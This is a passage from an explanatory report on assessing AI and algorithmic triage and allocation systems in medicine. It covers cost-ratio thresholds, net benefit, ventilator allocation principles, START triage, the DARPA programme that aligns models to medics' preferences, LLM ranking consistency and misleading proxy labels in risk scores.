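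The researchers could not reproduce ChatGPT Health because the version in the original test was no longer available and its instructions and safeguards were secret. They used GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on, as a stand-in. They also caution that the threshold does not explain the whole problem. Even at the same false-alarm rate, ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed, perhaps because it did not apply one consistent ratio.

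When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to count a miss five or ten times as much as a false alarm, the share of emergencies caught rose by roughly 50% with no increase in false alarms. Lowering the threshold for flagging an emergency normally produces more false alarms. The lack of any increase here suggests that the instruction also made the model's decisions more consistent with its own estimates.

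Small models, which an organisation might choose to keep patient data on its own computers, have more trouble with this kind of decision. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on cases from 20 datasets. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Their probabilities also shifted when the researchers added information about how serious an error would be, although the evidence had not changed. If a model raises its estimate of the risk because a miss would be serious, that seriousness is counted twice, once in the probability and again in the decision.

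Training the models on worked decisions reduced both faults, but the models trained to answer directly still made 16% to 43% of their decisions inconsistently when the researchers described the costs in a way not used in training. The researchers also withheld one or both costs from half the cases. Before training, models answering directly correctly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%. An assessor can run a similar check by deleting one of the costs from a system's instructions and seeing whether the system asks for it or gives advice without it.

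### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but the 190th may do more harm than the first because it takes up space that someone else needs. In the example, point A sends 119 people to hospital and point B sends about 238. Suppose the emergency department can treat only 150 of them promptly and takes them in order of arrival. All 24 emergencies caught at point A get prompt care, but only about 30 of the 47.5 caught at point B do. If the department has room for only 100, about 20 emergencies get prompt care at either point, so the 95 extra false alarms at B bring no benefit. A real hospital would sort patients again at the door, so somewhat fewer emergencies would miss prompt care.

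Crowding of this kind can be deadly when there are many casualties at once. *Management of mass casualty incidents*, a clinical guideline, cites research that found a direct relationship between over-triage, under-triage and deaths among critically injured people. *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, a review of triage tools for serious injuries, reports that several British ambulance services revised their tools during the Covid-19 pandemic to keep specialist trauma centres from being overwhelmed, and kept the new versions afterwards.

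The formula also adds up harm as though it all fell on one person, but an unnecessary trip to a crowded hospital harms other patients too. The woman at the clinic may reasonably want a lower threshold than the health service does, and an app she pays for might use one. The assessor therefore needs to know whether the ratio includes harm to other patients or only to the person seeking advice.

The harm from a false alarm or a missed emergency also differs between patients. Long stays in an emergency department are riskier for older people, so the same probability of an emergency could justify sending a healthy student there but not a frail 85-year-old. Dominitz and Manski allow each kind of patient a different threshold, but note that clinical guidelines commonly use one for everybody. They cite an American guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs for women whose five-year risk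 of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. By the formula, this threshold implies that failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating one who won't, whatever her age or her view of the side effects.

A single ratio is not enough when there are more than two possible answers. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tests language models on whether to refer a patient in Nigerian primary care immediately, refer them later the same day or treat them at the clinic. It scores the answers with three tables of penalties. In the table designed for places with plenty of hospital capacity, the penalty is 50 for treating a patient at the clinic when they needed immediate referral. In the table for places where hospitals are nearly full, the penalty for an unnecessary immediate referral is 8. The basic formula also ignores the value of waiting for more information.

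Even people with the same training disagree about the ratio. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is cancerous, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds for advanced surgery from 5% to 40%, which correspond to ratios from 19:1 to 1.5:1. In *Unmet needs in cellulitis diagnosis*, researchers asked 25 health professionals about a possible test for cellulitis, a skin infection. Fourteen prioritised catching every case, and nine prioritised avoiding false alarms.

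The disagreement may also be about money. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, modelled which patients English ambulance crews should take to a specialist trauma centre. The English health service's usual spending limit is £20,000 to £30,000 for each added year of life in full health. At £20,000, the best-value tool caught only 28.4% of severe injuries, but nearer £30,000 a different tool, which caught 87.5%, was better value. The American College of Surgeons recommends catching 95%.

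Van Calster and colleagues object to fixed sensitivity targets such as 95%, because the same sensitivity can require very different thresholds depending on how common the condition is and how many false alarms the system raises. A fixed target also hides the trade-off from the people who have to accept it. The trauma tools in *'Endless variation on a theme'* came with no stated acceptable ratio of false alarms to missed emergencies, so an ambulance service adopting one would have had to infer that ratio from the tool's results.

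### Comparing systems when people disagree about the ratio

Two managers who disagree about the ratio may still agree about which system to buy. Net benefit is a measure that lets them check. It counts the emergencies that a system catches and subtracts the false alarms, after scaling them down by the cost ratio. If t is the threshold and n is the number of patients:

Net benefit = (emergencies caught / n) − (false alarms / n) × t / (1 − t)

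At a ratio of 10:1, t is 1/11 and t / (1 − t) is 1/10, so ten false alarms cancel out one emergency caught. Researchers compare the result with two policies that need no software, escalating nobody and escalating everybody. The next table shows this comparison for points A and B, with results multiplied by 1,000.

| Cost ratio | Escalate nobody | Point A | Point B | Escalate everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
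| 1:1 | 0 | −71 | −142.5 | −900 |
| 4:1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −187.5 |
| 10:1 | 0 | 14.5 | 28.5 | −45 |
| 100:1 | 0 | 23.1 | 45.6 | 40.5 |

Judged by net benefit, anyone who counts a miss less than about four times as much as a false alarm would usually do better to escalate nobody, although A had the lower total of weighted errors in the earlier comparison. A is best only in a tiny range around 4:1, and B is best from there to about 300:1. A manager who favours 10:1 and one who favours 100:1 can therefore both choose B without settling their disagreement.

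A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, used one to compare tools for spotting serious injuries. They applied 22 tools to the ambulance records of 2,607 patients in England. For four tools, no alternative offered a better combination of sensitivity and false alarms. About 3.1% of injured patients had major trauma, and at that rate the published figures imply roughly the following choices.

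| Tool | Major trauma caught | False-alarm rate | Best if a miss counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma Score | 10% | 1% | 3 to 5 times as much |
| MATTS specific | 37% | 5% | 5 to 12 times as much |
| MATTS balanced | 58% | 13% | 12 to 25 times as much |
| MATTS sensitive | 72% | 24% | 25 to 85 times as much |

Here, managers who favour 10:1 and 20:1 would want different tools, so they have to settle their disagreement. The accuracy figures are theoretical, because the researchers applied each tool's rules to the records regardless of what the ambulance crews had decided. Crews who ignore or overrule a tool would get different results.

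Net benefit can also show that an accurate model adds little. The ovarian cancer model had an area under the curve of 0.91 among 894 women, nearly half of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit was 0.44, while giving every woman advanced surgery works out at 0.43. The difference is equivalent to correctly treating about 14 more cancers per 1,000 women with no extra unnecessary surgery, which may still be well worth having. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model poorly calibrated around the threshold can do worse than treating everybody or nobody.

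The standard calculation assumes that the hospital can act on every recommendation. Singh, Shah and Vickers adapted it for limited capacity in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (2023), using examples such as an intensive care unit with three free beds. The shortage reduced the model's benefit and changed the best way to allocate beds. Converting surgical beds for the patients at highest risk recovered some of the benefit, but each false alarm then carried a higher penalty. A hospital can do this calculation before it uses a model to guide care.

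### When the probability itself is doubtful

The threshold so far relies on the probability being right. In practice, a system estimates the probability from data and acts as if the estimate were accurate. Dominitz and Manski show that more data will not necessarily make this safe. If the model has the wrong form, for instance because it leaves out an important symptom, its estimates can remain wrong however many patients it learns from. The threshold that would be best with the true probabilities may then work poorly with the estimates.

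Suppose the nurse knows only that the woman's risk is between 2% and 20%. A miss does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, so the threshold of about 9% falls inside that range. For such cases, Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, favours the minimax regret rule. Regret is how much an option's expected harm exceeds that of the best option, given the true probability. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

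| | Expected cost if the risk is 2% | Expected cost if the risk is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 |
| Do not escalate | 0.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 − 0.80 = 1.20 |

Escalation is the better choice under this rule because 0.78 is less than 1.20. With two options and losses like these, applying the rule is equivalent to comparing the midpoint of the range, here 11%, with the threshold.

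Minimax regret differs from maximin, a more pessimistic rule which compares options only by their worst outcomes. *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* explains that the two lead to the same choice only in special cases. They agree about the woman, but would disagree if her risk could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. Maximin would favour sending her to hospital, because the worst expected cost would be 0.98 for escalating and 1.20 for not escalating. Minimax regret would favour keeping her at home, because the largest regret would be 0.78 for escalating and 0.32 for not escalating.

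Manski argues for minimax regret on the grounds that it measures how much not knowing the truth worsens a decision. An option with a small maximum regret is close to the best one whatever the true probability is. The rule assumes that the true probability lies within the range and that the cost ratio is known. It does not account for how likely each value in the range is.

Many decision theorists reject the rule for that last reason. If the nurse has good grounds for thinking the risk is probably near the bottom of the range, and her average estimate is 5%, the expected loss is 0.95 for escalating and 0.50 for not escalating. Averaging would then lead her to send the woman home, whereas minimax regret would lead her to send the woman to hospital. Manski accepts that averaging may be appealing, but only when there is a credible basis for the weights. Another objection is that regret depends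 on the best option available, so adding a third option can reverse the rule's choice between the first two, even if nobody would pick the new one.

The rule's recommendation depends entirely on the two ends of the range. If the upper end fell from 20% to 15%, the largest regret from not escalating would drop from 1.20 to 0.65, and the recommendation would change to sending the woman home. A developer who wanted fewer referrals could get them by lowering the upper end, so the assessor should ask what evidence supports each end.

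## Deciding who comes first when there is not enough help

Comparing the harm of a missed hospital admission with the harm of an unnecessary one can settle whether one person should go to hospital, but not which of three people should get the last ventilator, a machine that breathes for a patient, because all three may be far above any sensible threshold. Someone has to choose a principle for comparing them. Software that ranks patients applies such a principle even if its developer never chose one.

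### Three patients and one ventilator

Suppose a hospital has one free ventilator and three patients whose lungs are failing. The numbers are invented.

| | Retired teacher, 68 | Student, 24 | Paramedic, 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the ventilator | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Chance of survival with it | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| Increase in the chance of survival | 70 points | 40 points | 35 points |
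| Further years of life if the patient survives | 12 | 55 | 30 |
| Expected years of life gained | 8.4 | 22 | 10.5 |

A hospital that wants to save the most lives should choose the teacher, because the ventilator would raise her chance of survival the most. If it wants to save the most years of life, it should choose the student. If it helps the sickest first, it should choose the paramedic, who will certainly die otherwise. It should also choose the paramedic if it gives essential workers priority. If it wants to give everyone an equal chance, it should draw lots.

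The same principle can favor a different patient once treatment time is considered. Suppose the teacher needs the ventilator for 15 days and the student for only five. Three patients like the student could use it in turn, which would save 1.2 lives on average, compared with 0.7 for the teacher. A system that aims to save the most lives but ignores how long each patient needs the ventilator may therefore save fewer than it could.

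### The case for and against each principle

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assessed eight principles and concluded that none is sufficient alone. They also rejected the idea that doctors can avoid the choice by appealing to "medical need". Medical facts can show how likely the student is to survive, but not how to weigh his extra years against the teacher's better odds.

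The case for saving the most lives is that each life counts equally and nobody has to judge whose is worth more. But this ignores that some people have had far less life than others. Persad and colleagues ask whether a hospital should save one 20-year-old who might live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten.

Counting years of life saved takes into account that most people would rather gain 50 years than five. But the total is the same whether one person gains 40 years or 40 people gain one year each. This method also puts anyone with a shorter life expectancy at a disadvantage, whatever the reason.

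One way to help the worst off first is to treat the sickest first. This fits the strong feeling that people should rescue someone in immediate danger. It works well in an ordinary emergency department, where staff can treat the others later. In a lasting shortage, staff may never be able to treat the others, and the hospital may use its only ventilator on the patient least likely to benefit. Treating the sickest first also encourages exaggeration. Persad and colleagues report that some American transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were to get them organs.

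If the worst off are those who have had the least life, the student comes first. Defenders point out that everyone who reaches old age was once young, so favouring the young treats people equally over a lifetime. But applied strictly, the principle puts a newborn baby ahead of the student, which many people find wrong, and leaves old people with almost no chance of getting help.

A lottery is quick and hard to corrupt, and it gives equal weight to everyone's wish to live. It also leaves out almost everything else, so someone who would gain four months has the same chance as someone who would gain 40 years. A weighted lottery is a compromise. If the hospital set the chances in proportion to the increase in survival, the teacher would have a 48% chance, the student 28% and the paramedic 24%. First come, first served favours people who are well informed, have transport and can get away from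 work, even though it may look like a lottery.

Priority for essential workers makes sense if the paramedic will recover in time to save other people, but after weeks on a ventilator he may not. The category can also be abused. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle considered "social worth" when choosing patients for scarce dialysis machines, and drew criticism for favouring parents and churchgoers. A separate argument for priority is that society owes something to people who took risks for others, whether or not they can return to work.

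Persad and colleagues proposed combining several of these principles in the complete lives system. It favours younger people, considers prognosis and the number of lives saved, uses lotteries for close cases and gives priority to essential workers only in public health emergencies. People aged roughly 15 to 40 have the best chance of treatment. Critics object that this is unfair to children, who have lived even less. Persad and colleagues argue that adolescents have plans of their own and have already received years of care and education, which an early death would waste.

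The system is a framework rather than an algorithm, so a developer who wanted to automate it would have to supply the weights. If the score gave a fixed number of points for each life saved and one point for each year gained, the teacher would rank above the student only if a life counted for more than about 45 points. Someone has to choose and defend that number, as with the cost ratio.

### The crisis standards of the Covid pandemic

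Crisis standards of care are rules for hospitals that can no longer treat everyone normally. During the Covid pandemic, many American states and hospitals wrote or revised such rules in case ventilators ran out. Many of these rules ranked patients partly by the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which rates how badly each of six organ systems is failing, from 0 to 4. A high total suggests a low chance of survival. Some rules also gave lower priority to people with other illnesses likely to shorten their lives.

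Disability groups objected to plans that excluded people by diagnosis. An older Alabama plan described people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for a ventilator. The state withdrew it in April 2020 after complaints to the federal health department.

Deleting such exclusions does not solve the whole problem. The SOFA score includes a test of consciousness that depends partly on speech, so someone who could not speak before falling ill may appear closer to death. Measures that adjust years of life for their quality raise a deeper objection. Persad and colleagues cite a British scale that equates ten years with moderately impaired mobility to 8.5 years in perfect health. On that scale, if the student had such an impairment, his expected gain would fall from 22 years to 18.7, and he would rank below an otherwise identical student without one, even though he might value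 his life just as much.

A plan that favours people with longer life expectancy also gives less to racial groups whose lives poverty and discrimination have already shortened. Scores that predict short-term survival can also be unfair. One such score, SOFA, uses creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Long-term kidney disease raises creatinine and is more common among Black Americans. American researchers found that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients, so they could have lost ventilators to people with no better chance of survival.

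The strongest reply is that more people die when prognosis is ignored. In the example, an equal lottery would save 0.48 of a life on average, and choosing the teacher would save 0.70. Some of the extra deaths would be in the groups the lottery was meant to protect. This argument supports assessing each person's chance of short-term survival and correcting the score where it is wrong, but not estimating how good someone's life will be afterwards.

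### Sorting casualties by a fixed rule

After a bombing or a train crash, responders have no time to debate principles. Many use START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), a procedure that aims to save as many people as possible. The responder goes through these steps with each patient and stops as soon as one gives a colour:

1. A patient who can walk is green, for minor injuries.
2. If the patient is not breathing, the responder opens the airway. A patient who then starts breathing is red, for immediate treatment. One who does not is black, for dead or expected to die.
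3. A patient who takes more than 30 breaths a minute is red.
4. A patient with no pulse at the wrist, or whose skin takes more than two seconds to regain its colour after pressure, is red.
5. A patient who cannot follow simple commands is red. One who can is yellow, for treatment that can wait.

A 70-year-old man with a crushed leg cannot walk, but he takes 22 breaths a minute, has good circulation and follows commands, so he is tagged yellow. A woman pulled from under debris who breathes only after a responder opens her airway is tagged red. The black tag is the harshest decision. An ambulance crew with one patient would usually keep trying to revive someone who was not breathing, but at a disaster the crew moves on to people it has a better chance of saving.

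START gives every case a correct colour, which makes it easy to test software on. The colour is correct only in the sense that it follows from the steps, so a patient correctly tagged yellow may still die. START also does not rank patients within a colour, so choosing which of two red patients gets the only ambulance would raise the same problem as the ventilator.

In *Syn-STARTS*, Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on this task. Few written cases existed, so they had another model write 2,000 and used automated checks to confirm that each description fitted its colour. Three doctors could not reliably tell these cases from ones written by experts. The next table compares the models' accuracy on 54 expert-written cases with their average accuracy on sets of synthetic cases that had the same mix of colours.

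| Model | Expert-written cases | Synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 57% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57% | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 85% |

Synthetic cases are a less trustworthy substitute than the researchers concluded. They based their conclusion on a correlation of 0.92 between models' scores on the two sets of cases, but this falls to about 0.55 without Mistral 7B, which did badly on both. Four of the models also scored 13 to 28 points higher on the synthetic cases, so anyone who saw only those results would have thought those models much safer. The synthetic cases used a narrower vocabulary, about 187 different words per set compared with 310, which may have made them easier.

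The instructions also defined the four categories only by how urgently patients needed care and left out the START steps, so some errors may reflect a clinical judgement that differs from the rule. Newer models would probably do better, but a short conventional program can apply START perfectly once it has the measurements. It is more sensible to use a language model to extract the breathing rate and other signs from a responder's notes, and an assessor can test that step separately.

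### Matching a system to one person's choices

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with difficult decisions where no rule gives the answer. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, explains that the programme treats trust as a person's willingness to delegate such a decision to an algorithm. Its hypothesis is that people will delegate more readily to a system that makes hard choices as they would.

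The researchers use measurable tendencies, called decision attributes, to describe how someone chooses. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, uses four. Merit focus is how strongly medics favour patients who were not to blame for what happened. Affiliation focus is how strongly they favour members of their own unit. The other two are how much medics protect their own safety and whether they search for more casualties or stay with the patients they have.

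The researchers measure these tendencies by asking a person to choose between options in written scenarios, and then need a way to make a language model choose similarly. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) used instructions that described an attribute, such as fairness, and told the model to show a high or low level of it. To make the results more stable, the researchers ran each scenario five times with the high instruction and five times with the low one. If the target was high, each answer to the high instruction counted for the option chosen, and each answer to the low instruction counted against it. On 62 triage scenarios, the best model, Llama 2 13B, initially matched the requested setting about half the time. With this method, it matched high settings 83% of the time and low settings 86%.

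Changing a model's instructions can reverse its decision about whom to treat first. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The thief's injuries are worse, and without further instructions the model chose to treat him first. When the researchers set "moral desert" to high, it chose the other person and cited that person's greater moral merit.

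Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, separated the scoring from the choice. The model scores each option on each attribute from 0 to 1, and a formula selects the option closest to the person's profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.8 on affiliation and 0.3 on merit. Treating a soldier from her unit scores 0.9 and 0.4, and treating a stranger scores 0.1 and 0.5. The distances from her profile are:

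- soldier from her unit: √((0.8 − 0.9)² + (0.3 − 0.4)²) = 0.14
- stranger: √((0.8 − 0.1)² + (0.3 − 0.5)²) = 0.73

The system treats the soldier. If the medic's affiliation score were 0.2, the distances would be 0.71 and 0.22, and the system would treat the stranger. An assessor can inspect the scores, which is an advantage over a model that outputs only a choice. But in this basic form, the severity of the injuries affects the result only if it is one of the attributes. Adams and colleagues tested the method on everyday moral questions and ratings of chatbot answers, so their accuracy figures do not measure how well it works in triage.

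A model can also fail to imitate one person's decisions from examples. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models which patient in each of 200 pairs a doctor should see first and compared the answers with his own. The models' agreement with him, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.17 to 0.23. After seeing 100 of his other decisions, GPT-4o rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but Gemini Advanced fell from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.17 to 0.05. The models are now old and the standard was one doctor's opinion, but the result is a good reason to measure agreement again after any attempt to improve it.

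### What the military trials found

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. They measured the participants' attributes, then showed them decisions by systems that matched their profile closely, matched it poorly or had no profile to match (the baseline). The better the match, the more people trusted the system, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several together. When people had to delegate to either the matched system or the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

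The two results are compatible, but the 85% is easy to misread. A correlation of 0.22 means the match accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. Because the choice was forced, people who would not have delegated to either system still had to pick one. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* also describes the programme's 85% target for its next phase as a preference for matched systems over baseline ones, which is much easier to achieve than having people hand over 85% of their decisions.

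DARPA (2022) had planned a more demanding comparison, in which triage professionals would see decisions from matched systems, baseline systems and a human expert without knowing which was which. In a British trial in October 2025, medics reviewed the decisions of a "medic" and learned only afterwards that it was AI, according to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* from Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory. Concealing the AI prevents prejudice against machines from affecting the answers, but it also means that the trial measures trust in a supposed colleague. People may be less willing to delegate once they know that the colleague is software.

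### Does a match make the decision right?

There is a reasonable case for matching. If experts disagree and none is clearly wrong, an organisation has to let somebody's judgement prevail, and the medic in charge is an obvious candidate. She can then predict what the system will do and take responsibility for it. This seems a suitable way to decide whether to search for more casualties or stay with the present ones.

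Affiliation focus is different because measures of alignment and trust leave out the views of the patients it disadvantages. A medic who favours her own unit will probably trust a system that does the same, and the system will score well on both measures, whatever a wounded stranger would think of it. Hu and colleagues define fairness partly as not valuing people more because of their group, so a system that faithfully copied this medic's preferences would be unfair by the research programme's own definition.

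The First Geneva Convention also limits the choice, allowing only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. A system that put a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a badly wounded stranger would break that rule, even if it closely matched the medic's own decisions. The questions about affiliation in the British trial involved comparable injuries, so affiliation would act as a tie-breaker. Even then, a lottery would be easier than affiliation to justify to the person who was not put first.

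Trust in a decision therefore does not show that it is right. Before considering any alignment score, an assessor should ask which attributes the organisation allows to vary between medics and which it fixes for everyone. Measuring affiliation focus is still useful, because an army that knows its medics favour their own unit can train them not to.

### Do language models rank people consistently?

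Whatever principle a model uses to set priorities, if it puts patient A ahead of B and B ahead of C, it should put A ahead of C. If it puts C ahead of A, the three form a circular triad, and no ranking can be consistent with all three judgements. This problem arises when a model compares patients two at a time, which developers may prefer because language models handle long lists poorly. It cannot arise when a system gives each patient a single number and sorts by it.

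Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured this with the coefficient of consistency, which dates from 1940. If T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible for that many patients, then:

coefficient = 1 − T / T_max

It is 1 when there are no circles and 0 when the number of circles reaches its maximum, T_max. For n patients, T_max is n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even and n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd.

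Suppose the model puts patient A ahead of three others, but puts B ahead of C, C ahead of D, and D ahead of B. There is one circular triad, and T_max is 4 × 12/24 = 2, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. That sounds poor, but if the hospital has one ventilator, the choice of A is clear. If it has two, the second goes to B, C or D depending on how the software happens to break the circle. An assessor therefore needs to know where in the ranking the circles fall, as well as how many there are.

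Pokharel and colleagues tested three small models that could run on their own computer, because the data were sensitive. The cases came from 1,584 assessments of single adults, families and young people seeking homelessness services in St Louis, and from 500 visits to a Boston emergency department. The researchers also ran each ranking twice, with different samples of pairs, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the coefficient of consistency first and tau second.

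| Cases | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek R1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless families | 0.87; 0.88 | 0.82; 0.88 | 0.79; 0.93 |
| Homeless young people | 0.92; 0.92 | 0.85; 0.89 | 0.84; 0.92 |
| Emergency patients | 0.90; 0.89 | 0.84; 0.90 | 0.82; 0.90 |

Llama's answers were the least contradictory in every group, including single adults. Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next, although its lead among emergency patients was negligible. A buyer who checked only one of these two measures could therefore choose the wrong model for their purpose.

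These values leave room for many arbitrary decisions, even though they look high. For emergency patients, they imply a circle (A before B, B before C, but C before A) in about one of every 40 groups of three with Llama and one in 22 with Qwen, compared with one in four for coin flips. A tau of 0.90 means that about 5% of pairs changed places between runs, which could decide whether someone near the cut-off gets housing.

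Larger models may well be more consistent, and the test is easy enough to repeat on them. The researchers suggest starting with a small sample. Ranking 30 people requires 435 comparisons. More comparisons should help if the coefficient is high but the rankings vary between runs, but they will not fix a low coefficient. The explanations are also worth reading, because they sometimes supported the person the model had not chosen.

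A model that always ranked people alphabetically would score 1 on both measures, so consistency does not show that the principle is right. In the St Louis test, the instructions gave priority to the household more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even after receiving help. This is close to "sickest first", and may favour the households that benefit least from help. Pokharel and colleagues note a conflict between policies, which often require caseworkers to serve the most vulnerable, and managers, who judge caseworkers on outcomes, which are best when help goes to those who benefit most. If the agency does not specify which aim the model should follow, this conflict may cause some of the model's contradictions.

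### Who can choose the principle

Persad and colleagues argue that an allocation system is legitimate only if people can understand it, discuss it publicly and have it revised, and if it is hard to corrupt. They add that fair procedure is necessary but does not guarantee a just result. A system fails the first condition if it relies on a language model whose priorities nobody has written down, or if its supplier keeps its weights secret.

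This suggests that a public body that answers to voters, such as a health ministry or a state government, should choose the principle, within discrimination law and after consulting the people affected. A hospital can apply the principle and clinicians can estimate survival, but neither they nor the developer has special authority to decide how many years of the student's life outweigh the teacher's better odds. Expert committees have made such choices without asking the public before, as when one gave scarce penicillin to American soldiers ahead of civilians in the 1940s.

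Surveys cited by Persad and colleagues found that people prefer to give scarce life-saving treatment to the young, but regard the death of an adolescent as worse than that of a baby. Public deliberation lets people hear the arguments before they answer. In forums across Maryland before the pandemic, residents and health workers tended to put the chance of survival first, though many wanted more than one principle to count.

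Neither method can settle the question by majority vote, because most people are not disabled and a majority could easily approve a rule that leads to the deaths of disabled people. The public body therefore has to set some limits before it consults anyone, and publish them with the principle it adopts. An assessor can then give the system the case of the three ventilator patients and change one detail at a time, such as the student's mobility or the paramedic's job. The assessor checks whether the answer changes only when the published principle requires it to.

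## Checking what a risk score has learned to predict

A system can follow the published principle exactly and still help the wrong patient if its risk scores don't measure what the principle requires. To save the most lives, a hospital needs to know each patient's chance of survival with and without a ventilator, but its records show only what happened to past patients under the treatment they received.

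Developers usually build a risk score from such records. They choose a recorded outcome as the label, fit the score to predict this label from the rest of the record, and test it on records they set aside. A score that passes this test predicts the label for similar patients who get similar treatment. The test won't reveal a misleading label, because it uses the same label.

### Labels that stand in for what matters

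A proxy label is a recorded outcome that developers use in place of the one they care about. Triage is meant to identify who will come to harm without prompt care, but no hospital records that directly. Pokharel and colleagues used emergency records from Boston and treated the triage nurse's urgency score as the correct answer. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) explains that other tests of language models on triage records also compare the models with ratings by nurses or doctors. Yet Sax and colleagues found that nurses in California identified only 66% of critically ill patients. A model that copied those nurses perfectly would match every label and still miss about a third of these patients. It would also copy any prejudice in the ratings, and Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, point to evidence of persistent gender disparities in how people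 assess urgency.

Using later events as the label avoids relying on the nurse's opinion but introduces other errors. If the label is admission to intensive care within a day, a very ill patient who arrives when the unit is full may count as a mild case.

The best-known example of a proxy label comes from an American algorithm that predicted patients' medical costs to find those who needed extra care. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues cite the research on this case and argue that what a score predicts often matters more for fairness than the information it uses. Public debate tends to focus on the inputs, such as whether a score includes race or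 age.

### Outcomes recorded only for some people

Suppose 1,000 breathless patients visit a clinic. Staff give a heart-attack blood test to the 300 who also have chest pain, and 30 of them are having a heart attack. The 700 without chest pain are not tested, although 14 of them are having heart attacks too. If a developer leaves out the untested patients, the score will not have been fitted to anyone like the 69-year-old woman, who has no chest pain. Counting them as healthy instead would produce a score that puts her risk at zero.

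Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, but the clinic could search death registers and other hospitals' files for the missing heart attacks, or test a random sample of the patients it would normally leave untested.

Waiting lists lose the opposite kind of patient, because when doctors give organs to the people in greatest need, the sickest patients leave the list just as their risk of death peaks. If developers stop following them at that point, waiting looks safer than it is. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper, describes a correction that gives more weight to patients who stayed on the list despite resembling those who received livers. If three of every four patients with a certain profile got a transplant, the fourth would count as four people. The correction works only if the records contain the information that guided the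 doctors' choices. It also makes the results depend heavily on a few patients, and the paper reports wide margins of error.

### Treatment that makes a dangerous condition look mild

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described an older model that had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as lower-risk than other pneumonia patients. The pattern in the data was real, but as Narayanan and colleagues explain, it arose because hospitals had sent the asthma patients to intensive care, where they received better treatment. Researchers noticed the problem before any hospital used the model.

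The following invented numbers show how this happens.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
| Treatment in the records | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
| Deaths in the records | 10 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
| Deaths if everyone had gone to an ordinary ward | 40 (20%) | 80 (10%) |

A score fitted to these records gives asthma patients a 5% risk and the others 10%. Both figures are perfectly calibrated. If the hospital then decides that patients below 8% don't need intensive care, it will move the asthma patients to an ordinary ward, where 40 of the next 200 will die instead of 10.

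Adding the treatment to the score's inputs would not solve this. No asthma patient in the records went to an ordinary ward, so the records cannot be used to estimate how these patients would fare there. The hospital would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a clinical trial or hospitals with a different admission policy.

### The British liver score

Until 2018, a donated liver in the UK usually went to a transplant centre in the donor's area, and the centre chose a patient according to need. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes the national scheme that replaced this system. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, offers most livers from brain-dead donors according to a Transplant Benefit Score. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to individual centres.

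When a liver becomes available, the score makes two predictions for each compatible patient on the main list:

benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

The patient with the largest benefit gets the first offer. Both predictions cover only the next five years, so the largest possible benefit is five years. The table shows how this limit affects two invented patients.

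| | Woman, 30 | Man, 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 35 | 15 |
| Years gained | 32 | 14 |
| Years gained within the five-year limit | 2 | 4 |

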